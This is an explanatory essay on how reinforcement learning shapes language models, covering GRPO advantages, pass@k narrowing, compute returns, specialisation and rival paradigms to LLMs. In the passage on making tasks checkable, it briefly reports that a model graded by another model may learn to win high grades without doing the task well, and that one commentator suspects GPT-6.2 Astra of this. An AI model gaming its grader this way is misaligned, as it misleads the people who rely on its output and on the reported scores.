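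Next, the training program compares each reward with the group average. In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, each answer gets an advantage:

A = (r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Gradient descent then changes the weights to make right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

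Suppose each approach has a score z, and the model chooses it with probability proportional to e^z. One update, averaged over the eight answers with a learning rate of 0.5, raises algebra from 20% to 27.5% and cuts the shortcut from 75% to 66.9%. Geometry rises from 5% to 5.5% because the shortcut has become less likely. The success rate is now 33%. The model then writes new answers with its updated weights, and the procedure repeats.

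If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. With standard GRPO, the model therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Developers need hard problems that the model can sometimes solve, and the set of such problems changes as the model improves.

### What the extra computing power buys

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to make good use of long reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord, of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, estimated that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from this longer reasoning. They did somewhat better with answers of the same length, but much better when they wrote about 30 times as much.

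Ord concluded from charts that OpenAI and Anthropic had published that raising a model's score on a reasoning test from 20% to 80% through longer reasoning typically takes about 100 times as much computing power per question. That is about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase, and the user pays for the extra computing power again with every question.

The returns to reinforcement learning looked worse. On OpenAI's charts, the same rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much computing power in this stage of training. Ord compared this with the step from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about 100 times as much pretraining. Earlier research suggested that matching such a step through inference would take about 1,000 times as much inference. Since reinforcement learning requires the square of the increase that inference does, matching one GPT generation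 would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, cited this estimate and complained that people were borrowing the prestige of pretraining's scaling laws for a method that had no well-fitted public trend.

Developers didn't notice the poor returns at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total used for training by only 9%. Multiplying it by ten again nearly doubles the total, and a third tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord read a chart from xAI as showing that Grok 4 had already used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

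*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), also by Ord, attributes the inefficiency to how little information a reward carries. In pretraining, the model receives the true next token at every position, which provides about 3 bits late in training. In reinforcement learning, it may generate 10,000 tokens before receiving a reward that indicates whether it succeeded, which provides at most one bit. For a task of a million tokens, pretraining provides millions of times more information per token. The reward carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds one time in eight, the reward carries about 0.54 bits.

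Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth more than others. Knowing that a proof works, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's comment on a discussion board. Developers may also be able to reward partial success. The calculation explains why reinforcement learning might be inefficient, but we can't use it to predict how much capability a given budget will produce.

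Progress over the following year suggests that Ord's curves were a poor guide to the field's pace. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning. If Ord read xAI's chart correctly, Grok 4 used about 2.5 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning alone. So most of the later Claude models improved without anything like another 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ord's curves show how performance changes when a developer uses more compute with a fixed method, but better methods and better pretrained models shift the whole curve.

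The cost of using models has also continued to fall. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 in November 2026 mostly show its models matching the top scores of Anthropic's Fable and Opus, at a much lower price for a given score. OpenAI chose the charts, and price is not quite the same as computing cost. Still, a 100-fold increase is much easier to afford if prices fall. If the cost of a given score fell tenfold a year, a result that is 100 times too expensive today would be affordable in two years.

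### Does training add abilities or only select among them?

The best evidence that reinforcement learning stays close to the pretrained model comes from a measure called pass@k. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers don't know p, so they usually draw a larger number of answers, N, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the N would include at least one correct one. With N = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, the chance is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

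Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, a model that solves each of two problems 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5%, but with 256 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve both. Another model that solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second has a pass@1 of 45%, but a pass@256 of only 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions further trained with reinforcement learning. The further-trained versions did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems when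 both versions had 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of reasoning about images showed the same reversal.

The original model's correct answers do not seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer rested on valid reasoning. On a harder competition test, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The team concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but had not given it new ones. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did expand what it could solve.

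The toy problem shows how the narrowing can happen. Suppose that after more training the model uses algebra 85% of the time, geometry 5% and the shortcut 10%. In about two thirds of rounds, none of the eight answers will use geometry. If seven use algebra and one uses the shortcut, the next update lowers geometry from 5% to 4.4%, even though geometry is a valid method. This does no harm on a problem that algebra also solves, but the same weights determine the model's approach to other problems, including some that only geometry can solve.

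Several other experiments fit this account. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that answers to 50 training problems converged on a few recurring patterns. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that reinforcement learning compressed a model's internal representations into fewer directions and made its output less varied. *AGPO* (2026) starts from the same diagnosis and proposes an asymmetric update meant to preserve the answers the original model could reach.

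### The case that it does add something

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but attribute the drop to the way developers usually train models. If one of eight answers to a problem is right, the best estimate of the model's success rate on it is 1/8, which already gives a pass@256 of essentially 100%. Further training on the problem can't improve this figure, but it can still make the model less likely to try rare approaches.

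They somewhat overstate how much one success shows. A problem with p = 1% has about an 8% chance of producing a success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92%. Even so, their experiments support the main point. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Its average pass@256 on two harder tests fell from 79.7% before training to 75.2% after the fifth pass and 70.6% after the last. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, so about half of the loss in pass@256 came after pass@1 had almost stopped improving.

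The fall also hid some gains. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. When the team updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original level on two difficult tests. This works because they penalized every wrong answer even when the whole group was wrong, which standard GRPO does not do. Making the usual mistakes less likely leaves more probability for answers the model has not yet tried.

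They turned this into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. The table compares BBG's pass@256 with that of REINFORCE, a standard method.

| Test | Original model | REINFORCE | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
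| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG mostly prevents losses. Its one large gain is ten percentage points on AIME, which is only three more problems solved out of 30. It also loses some first-try accuracy, with a pass@1 of 37.1% on OlympiadBench compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that selecting old abilities can be cleanly separated from adding new ones. Small improvements in individual steps can let a model solve long problems that it almost never solved before. Suppose a problem takes 50 independent steps, each of which the model gets right 80% of the time. Its chance of success is about 0.0014%, and even with 256 attempts it would solve the problem less than 0.4% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, without teaching it any new kind of step, the chance becomes 7.7%, and 256 attempts almost always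 include a success.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes the stricter view that, without an outside source of exploration, ordinary training can only exploit, preserve or lose what the original model already contained. This claim is hard to refute because a language model gives some probability to almost any text. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. "Already contained" therefore means little without a stated limit on attempts. Raising the chance of success from one in a million to one in two creates a useful ability, even if the original model could technically have produced the same solution.

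A high pass@k is also useful only if someone can recognize the right answer among the k attempts. A company that asks a model for a business plan can't run 256 plans and keep the one that worked. For such tasks, first-try accuracy matters more than coverage, and reinforcement learning improves first-try accuracy, at least on the tasks used for training. The loss of coverage is more serious for open research problems with checkable answers, where an unlikely idea may be the valuable one.

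These experiments all used models of at most 32 billion parameters and much less training than the leading companies can run. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could eventually make a model outperform the original at large k. Chen and colleagues found that longer training on the same few thousand problems worsened the results, but this may not apply to a developer who keeps adding new and harder problems.

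### Is the narrowed model stuck?

Standard reinforcement learning trains a model to raise pass@1, so a drop in pass@256 is not by itself evidence of a local optimum. A model can lose coverage while its pass@1 steadily improves. To show that it was stuck, one would need evidence that its average reward had stopped rising, that much better weights existed, and that small changes to its current weights could not reach them.

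In the toy problem there is no such trap. If J is the overall success rate, the average update (leaving out the division by the standard deviation) raises the score of a correct approach in proportion to

p × (1 − J)

where p is the probability of that approach. This is positive until the model always succeeds, so the path always leads uphill. But if the only correct approach has p = 10⁻⁶, the push is minute, and a sample of eight will almost never include it. The model sits on a plateau like those around saddle points, and for a developer with a limited budget a plateau can be as bad as a trap.

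A real network shares its weights between problems, so local optima remain possible. Researchers could test for one by training a model further after heavy reinforcement learning, using a different method or a wider set of problems. If small updates restored the lost solutions without reducing first-try accuracy, the model was not stuck. If such updates failed but the same method worked from the original pretrained weights, reinforcement learning would have led the model into something like the valley in the argument. Developers could still restart from a saved copy of the original weights.

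Evolution strategies offer one different method. They make many copies of a model, change all the weights of each copy slightly at random, and score the copies on a set of problems. The random changes that produced high scores then determine how to move the original:

w ← w + (α/nσ) × Σ Rᵢεᵢ

Here n is the number of copies, εᵢ the random change to copy i, σ the size of the changes, Rᵢ that copy's score and α the size of the step. With one weight and two copies, if adding 0.1 gives a score of 62% and subtracting 0.1 gives 58%, the weight moves up. The method needs no gradient. Gan and Isola also started from randomly changed copies, but they took a vote among the best copies' answers instead of combining the copies into one model.

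Cognizant's *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports tests of this method on models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Evolution strategies raised first-try accuracy and stayed above the original model up to 128 attempts, while reinforcement learning could fall below it. For one 7-billion-parameter model, Cognizant counted the problems that each method gained and lost relative to the original:

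| Test | Evolution strategies: gained / lost | Reinforcement learning: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 / 3 | 3 / 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 / 15 | 33 / 49 |
| Minerva | 22 / 6 | 16 / 40 |

Evolution strategies gained 84 problems in total, against 52 for reinforcement learning. They therefore did more than just change the model less, which would have reduced the gains as well as the losses. Cognizant's explanation is that the method looks for weights that still perform well after small random changes, and never directly pushes probability towards particular answers.

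The results are good evidence that small changes to the pretrained weights can produce better models, and that standard reinforcement learning misses some of them. However, Cognizant was promoting its own research, all of the tests are in mathematics, and the results were close for some combinations of model and test. BBG avoids most of the same losses while still using gradients, so gradient descent is probably not their main cause.

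Improbable AI argues that pretraining on human text can trap models in local optima because it ties reasoning too closely to knowledge. It makes a more radical proposal, which is to teach reasoning from scratch by reinforcement learning on simplified artificial tasks. The idea is somewhat plausible, since game-playing systems have surpassed people by learning from their own play. But an untrained model would almost never produce a correct answer to reward, so the training has to start with very easy tasks.

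### The specialisation argument

In July 2026 two researchers gave a different reason to expect a plateau. They accept that reinforcement learning works very well where a program can check the answer, but think that most valuable work can't be checked this way.

The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher who had been optimistic about language models, now thinks the newest ones are becoming more specialised instead of more versatile. In his view, they keep improving at programming and advanced mathematics, while the quality of their language and their grasp of simple logic stagnate or decline. Hunt thinks earlier models improved broadly as a side effect of training on a broad collection of text, and that reinforcement learning on selected tasks will not reproduce this broad improvement. He is only about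 40% confident, and says that combining specialised models might prove him wrong.

Andrew Ho left OpenAI that month after eight months there. In an interview with Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, he said that capabilities had advanced fastest where results were easy to check, that most of the money had gone to those areas, and that everything else was still stuck. The Decoder quotes him explaining that other work is harder to train for because, even if developers can watch a skilled person do a job well, they often can't tell whether a different approach would have turned out better or worse. Reinforcement learning depends on that comparison, since the model has to make several attempts and get feedback on which were good.

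Ho's new company sells training data for this sort of work, so he profits if laboratories believe him. But he also held about $700,000 of OpenAI shares that he was not yet allowed to sell, and he was telling people that they were overpriced. He does give a specific example from bioinformatics, where he says GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at complex scientific analyses only about 30% of the time.

Few dispute that tasks with a clear test of success are the easiest to automate by training, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explains in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. The dispute is over how much the improvement carries over to other tasks. *A Bear Case* predicted in 2025 that reinforcement learning would not generalize meaningfully beyond tasks with such a test.

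Older reinforcement-learning systems give some reason to expect that training in one area will help little in others. Ord recalls that DeepMind hoped its Atari system would use what it had learned from one game to play others, but training on one game usually made the next harder to learn. He predicted that as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, models would show fewer surprising new abilities outside the areas they had trained on. The narrow specialists among Gan and Isola's altered copies also suggest that skills may not carry over.

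OpenAI has also released models that fit Hunt's description. In January 2026, Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* reported that Altman had admitted the company "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing. Ten months later, thezvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was in the past.

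Neither case shows that progress in mathematics must make writing or judgement worse. Altman explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding and had neglected the rest, a decision the company can reverse. Earlier models also had plenty of reinforcement learning, so if they understood their users better than Astra does, the training doesn't inevitably ruin that skill.

Some evidence also suggests that abilities do carry over. A participant in the discussion of *Current limitations of LLMs* (2026) points out that models can write poetry, guess facts about people from small cues and operate a computer with a mouse, all without much explicit training. Successive versions of Claude have also got better at Pokémon, apparently without specific training on it. A sceptic can reply that developers do train models to use computers and that the internet is full of guides to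 the game. Some general habits, such as noticing and correcting mistakes, probably help with both kinds of task.

None of this is a clean test. The best one would take two copies of one pretrained model, train one further with reinforcement learning only on mathematics and code, and have experts blindly compare their work on tasks such as editing, negotiation and planning. Comparisons between commercial models can't isolate the effect, because each new version also differs in pretraining and data. Wiblin (2026) calls the gap between clean and messy tasks one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI. The best attempts to measure it so far include simulated vending-machine businesses and a real café with an AI manager.

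Developers can also make more tasks checkable. Burkov noted that rewards were at first limited to mathematics, logic and code but had recently spread to factual questions that require several searches. Where no program can check the result, another model can grade it, but the trained model may then learn to get high grades without doing the task well. thezvi suspects that Astra does this. In 2025 there were rumours of a universal verifier at OpenAI that would provide rewards in every field, but according to The Decoder, nothing concrete had come of them by the following April.

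If training in one field does little to improve a model in others, and no universal verifier appears, developers can still make progress one field at a time by paying for targeted data. Ho expects them to spend more than $100 billion on it in the coming years. $100 billion is about 13% of what the large cloud companies were on course to invest in 2026 alone, so his view implies that progress will be uneven and expensive, but not that it will stop soon.

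Patel explains why even that might not be enough. A biologist at a dinner told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher who was also there replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objected that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such tasks, which change from day to day. Nobody will build a training set for each of them, so a model that could do the whole job would have to learn as it worked.

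## Has AI research settled too early on language models?

Critics would like researchers to build other kinds of systems, such as models that learn as they work, instead of improving LLMs. They think the field committed to language models before anyone had fairly tested the alternatives. This is the LLM Valley argument applied to the research field.

### How a field could get stuck

Suppose funders have $10 billion a year to divide between LLMs and a rival approach. LLMs score 100 on some measure of usefulness and gain one point per billion dollars. The rival scores 40 but gains three points per billion. If the rival gets all the money, it catches up in two years. If it gets a tenth, it gains three points a year while LLMs gain nine, and the gap grows. The gap shrinks only if the rival gets more than a quarter of the money, and funders who back whichever approach has the higher score will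 never give it that much.

Funders have good reasons to back the approach that scores higher. Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told Patel in November 2025 that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk investment. A company that buys more data and chips knows it will get a better model, but it can't know what paying for research will produce. As a result, he said, everyone started doing the same thing, and there are now more companies than ideas.

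Career incentives and benchmarks both favor work on language models. A researcher who makes an LLM slightly better can publish within months, while one who starts on a new kind of system may have no results for years. Most benchmarks pose a question in text and check the answer, so a robot that slowly taught itself to find its way around a kitchen would score zero. In Amii's *Rich Sutton's New Path for AI* (2024), the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton complained that AI researchers now work on what they can do and no longer notice what they can't.

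### The hardware lottery

The available chips also affect which ideas succeed. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example of a loser is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors work through instructions one at a time and spend much of their time fetching data from memory. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which a suitable chip can split into many small calculations and do all at once. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and films, turned out to be good at this. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to classify cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two cores and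 four GPUs.

Hooker worried that whichever approach won would now be hard to displace. A new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, so chip makers optimized for the networks that customers already used. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to better handle rotated objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs.

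*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the same worry to language models and suggests that chips optimized for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it. This example isn't very convincing, because text-diffusion models are usually transformers themselves and depend on the same matrix multiplications. A system that learns from one experience at a time would have a bigger problem, since GPUs are efficient only when they process many examples together.

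Even a small change to the standard design can take a lot of work to test. Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, gives the example of attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the ones before it. A new variant that runs 10% slower than the old one is still worth trying, but one that runs ten times slower probably isn't, so researchers have to write partly optimized code for a variant before they can find out whether it is any good. A tool called FlexAttention generates this code automatically for a class of variants. This makes small changes much easier to test, but it doesn't help researchers who want to replace attention with something completely different.

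The history supports both sides. Researchers neglected a better approach for decades, but that approach now dominates the field. It recovered because of hardware that companies had made for another purpose.

### Learning from the world instead of text

LeCun wants AI to learn how the world works mainly by observing it. His proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts the gist of what will happen and ignores the details. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess where every leaf on a tree will be. JEPA turns what it has seen, x, and what happens next, y, into lists of numbers, f(x) and f(y), and learns to predict the second list from the first. In simplified form, the loss is

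‖g(f(x)) − f(y)‖²

where g is the part that makes the prediction. If f leaves out the leaves, failing to predict them costs nothing. However, f could also turn everything into the same list, which would bring the loss to zero without any learning, so the designers have to add something to prevent this.

A robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the model, learned to move objects that it had not seen before, according to Transformer. LeCun's new company, AMI, hopes to build models that predict the effects of actions, so that a machine can compare plans before it acts. In theory, this approach could extend to goals like entering a new market, but for now it works only on fairly short and specific tasks. A robot's success at moving objects is weak evidence that such models could plan for a business, so the claim that world models would overtake LLMs at office work is still mostly theoretical.

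Sutton puts more weight on acting than on observing. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. People often cite it in support of scaling LLMs, but Sutton thinks LLMs fit only half of it, because they use enormous computing power but get their knowledge from human writing. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to have far more to learn from. Researchers can in principle start with human knowledge and switch to the scalable method later, but Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that in practice they get locked into the first approach and others overtake them. He admitted that he was speculating about why.

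Patel replied that LLMs may be the best place to start learning from experience. A model trained on internet text gets some hard problems right from the beginning, so reinforcement learning has correct answers to reward. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because a computer can work out the consequences of each step, while in the physical world it has to learn them by trying things. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a model couldn't start with text and then try things.

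Sutton also seems to accept part of Patel's point. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he counts Claude Code, a programming assistant that runs on an LLM, among the systems already capable of true discovery, because the code it writes either passes its tests or fails.

### Learning after training ends

Sutton's other complaint is that LLMs stop learning once developers freeze the weights. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, describe what their new company, Oak Lab, plans to do about it.

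Leaving the weights unfrozen is not enough, because training on one new example tends to damage what a model already knows. Suppose a model's answer is w₁ on an old task and w₁ + w₂ on a new one. The right answers are 1 for the old task and 3 for the new one, and the weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Gradient descent on half the squared error of the new task, with a learning rate of 0.5, raises both weights by 1. This corrects the new answer but changes the old one from 1 to 2. If w₁ instead has a learning rate of 0.01 and w₂ has one of 0.99, the weights move to 1.02 and 1.98. The new answer is still 3, and the old one changes only from 1 to 1.02.

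Oak Lab wants its systems to learn a suitable learning rate for each weight and to keep adding units with random weights throughout training. Gradient descent would then test which new units are useful. Ordinary training has random weights only at the start, and Sutton thinks it gradually uses up the variety they provide. Both ideas respond to something like the optimiser version of the LLM Valley argument, since Sutton thinks following gradients alone finds new concepts too slowly.

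Javed thinks developers could apply these methods to LLMs if they trained a new model from scratch. If he is right, the way out of the valley could be a better training method for LLMs rather than a different kind of system. He also points out that the programming tool Cursor already updates some of its models as people use them. But each update uses a large batch of data from many users, which is little help to someone who wants to teach a model something specific.

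Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, makes the stronger claim that a model can't make up for having frozen weights by reading and writing notes. He imagines training an LLM on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and nothing that depends on it. The model is then given linear-algebra textbooks and asked difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that it would fail.

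His reason is that a transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers once for each new token. The later chapters of a textbook make sense only to a reader who understands the earlier ones. A student builds this understanding over weeks, but the model has to rebuild it for every token in a limited number of steps. Byrnes argues that notes don't help, because the model reads them with the same unchanged weights, so they are as hard for it to interpret as the textbook.

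Another participant in the discussion thinks notes could help. When a model writes a token, a result from its last layer becomes an input to its first, so writing 1,000 tokens allows a chain of reasoning up to 1,000 times as long. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that it can absorb quickly. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits of information, while every layer works with thousands of numbers.

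Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it. A success would be strong evidence against his view, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because removing everything that depends on linear algebra from the training data would also remove much of modern physics and statistics and leave a weaker model. A fairer test might use a branch of mathematics developed after the model's training data ends.

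Researchers are looking for ways to update an LLM's weights from the text it reads. In February 2026, the company Sakana AI published a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to an LLM. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, but the method does suggest that frozen weights are a choice developers can change.

### Learning from very little data

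Sutskever thinks the basic problem is that models generalize much worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain this, since our ancestors depended on sight and movement for millions of years. It explains less well why people can also learn mathematics and programming from relatively little data, because our ancestors did neither. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning, and that AI researchers can probably find it. He has ideas about what the method is but would not share them with Patel.

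Mathematicians and programmers also use much older abilities, such as spatial imagination and language, so people may have inherited more of what they need for mathematics than Sutskever allows. But even if he is wrong about the cause, people still need less data than models.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind asks whether an LLM with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity, a discovery for which there was almost no data. He concludes that it could not. He thinks LLMs are good at induction (finding patterns in data) and increasingly good at deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions), but lack a form of abduction (inventing an explanation for something puzzling). The Decoder explains in *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* that Zahavy accepts that LLMs can choose between known explanations,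 as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He thinks they can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

Newton's theory of gravity had few errors to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that objects fall at the same rate whatever their mass. The one known anomaly, a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, looked like the effect of an undiscovered planet. A system that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no reason to replace the theory. Einstein started by imagining that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity, which led him to treat gravity and acceleration as equivalent. Zahavy thinks a machine would need a simulated world in which it could act and perform thought experiments of this kind.

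Zahavy's argument shows that fitting astronomical data would not have produced general relativity, but a trained LLM can also propose hypotheses that aren't prompted by prediction errors. He accepts that an AI might have noticed the conflict between Newton's physics and the theory of electromagnetism, and that it could plausibly have derived general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. The remaining step is choosing those assumptions, which hardly any human scientist has done on that scale. An AI that could do everything except invent general relativity would have general human ability by most standards.

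### Does technology advance by jumps?

Ruthenis has given a more general reason to expect that improving LLMs won't lead to general AI. Evolution can turn one species into another through small changes to DNA, and gradient descent can turn one program into another through small changes to the weights. Ruthenis argued that inventions share no equivalent of DNA or weights. Nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT, and the step from the simplest neural networks to transformers was not gradual either.

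The transformer is a poor example of a sudden breakthrough. When it was introduced in 2017, researchers had already been using attention for machine translation for three years, and its other components weren't new either. On a graph of the best language models' loss over time, the slope changes by less than a factor of two when the transformer arrives, with practically no jump. Small improvements can also add up to a large one. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants cut the training time to a fifteenth with 21 separate innovations, which affected almost every part of the model.

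Machine translation supports Ruthenis's argument better. Engineers had spent many years designing translation systems by hand, but from 2014, neural networks that worked in a completely different way quickly overtook them. In reply to critics, Ruthenis gave up the claim that no continuous path connects different inventions, but still expects general AI to come from a currently unpopular line of research.

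Both sides can be right, because a sudden change of design doesn't require a sudden change in performance. New technologies often start out worse than old ones, and most people switch when the new one becomes slightly better. The cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses. If AI works the same way, a successor to LLMs might cause no visible break in the performance trend.

But if inventors regularly jump to distant designs, AI researchers should be able to do the same, so Ruthenis's argument gives little reason to think the field is trapped.

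### How long would a new paradigm take?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, assumes for the sake of argument that general AI needs a new paradigm and estimates how long we might wait for one. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more.

Suppose t years have passed since the last breakthrough, and we have no idea how far we are through the gap before the next. Then every fraction of the gap is equally likely to be behind us. The next breakthrough comes within s years if at least t/(t + s) of the gap has already passed, and the chance of that is

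1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of an equally important advance within three more years is therefore 3/12, or 25%. Alexander does the same calculation for deep learning, which he dates to 2010. Applying the formula to other breakthroughs on his list gives very different answers:

| Last breakthrough of the required size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
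|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at answer time (2024) | 2 | 0.7 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander concludes that even people who expect a shift as big as deep learning should allow a 25% chance that it comes within three to five years, about when believers in LLMs expect general AI. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that an advance like the transformer takes more than 27 years. It also counts any advance of the right size, while the sceptics think general AI requires one that supplies the missing ability. If only half of such advances supplied it, the chance of getting one within three years would be only slightly above 12%.

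Alexander thinks the wait may be shorter than the formula suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI systems will increasingly help with the research. A new paradigm might also mature faster than the last one. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and large data centres now exist.

His other argument, about incentives, is that companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion in which they try existing proposals. Similarly, in the $10 billion example, if LLMs stop gaining points, funders lose nothing by moving their money, and the rival makes up a 60-point gap in two years.

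This is a good reply to the idea that a stall would last for decades, but a few months seems optimistic. Before a company can try a proposal, someone has to develop it, which takes years of work on systems that are worse than LLMs. If the best proposal also needed new chips, developing them would add two or three years, by Hooker's estimate.

### How far LLMs have already changed

The heads of the big LLM companies deny that they are in a valley. In The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman thinks the field lost time because researchers were too sure of what scaling couldn't do, and that critics like LeCun now stick to a position that the data have refuted. He points to an OpenAI model that disproved a mathematical conjecture as evidence that LLMs can produce new knowledge. But he concedes that they seem much worse than people at very long tasks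 that need a lot of judgement.

Altman has an obvious interest in the answer, but history partly supports him, since many experts did underestimate scaling. The disproof also refutes the view that LLMs can only repeat what people have written. It doesn't answer Zahavy's complaint about inventing new assumptions, because the conjecture the model disproved already existed. Even if LLMs keep improving, there could be a better approach that nobody has scaled.

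Another reply is that researchers have changed LLMs a great deal since 2022 without abandoning them. Barber remembers the early models as clean stacks of identical modules and compares Llama 3 with the much more complicated Nemotron 3 Ultra, each among the best open models of its time.

One change is mixture-of-experts, which divides parts of the model into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. A layer that uses eight of its 128 experts for each token does a sixteenth of the computation it would do with all of them. Another is hybrid attention, which combines standard attention with kinds that need less computation. Standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text of 100,000 tokens involves about 5 billion pairs and a text ten times as long about 500 billion. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so its computation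 grows only tenfold. Reinforcement learning also changed what developers train the models to do.

None of these changes required developers to start over with a worse system. Whether they count as leaving the valley depends on what "LLM" means. If a future model updated its weights as it worked, used Oak Lab's learning rates and still wrote text with a transformer, Altman could call it an LLM while Sutton called it a new paradigm. The argument that the field is stuck applies only to improvements that researchers can't reach by modifying a working LLM, and it is not clear that any of the missing abilities are among them.

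### Who is paying for the alternatives?

Investors also fund alternatives to LLMs. LeCun's startup AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, in a deal that valued it at $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its investors included Nvidia, whose chips run most LLMs. Sutskever's SSI had raised $3 billion by November 2025. Large companies are also working on alternatives, and Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build very large models that simulate the world.

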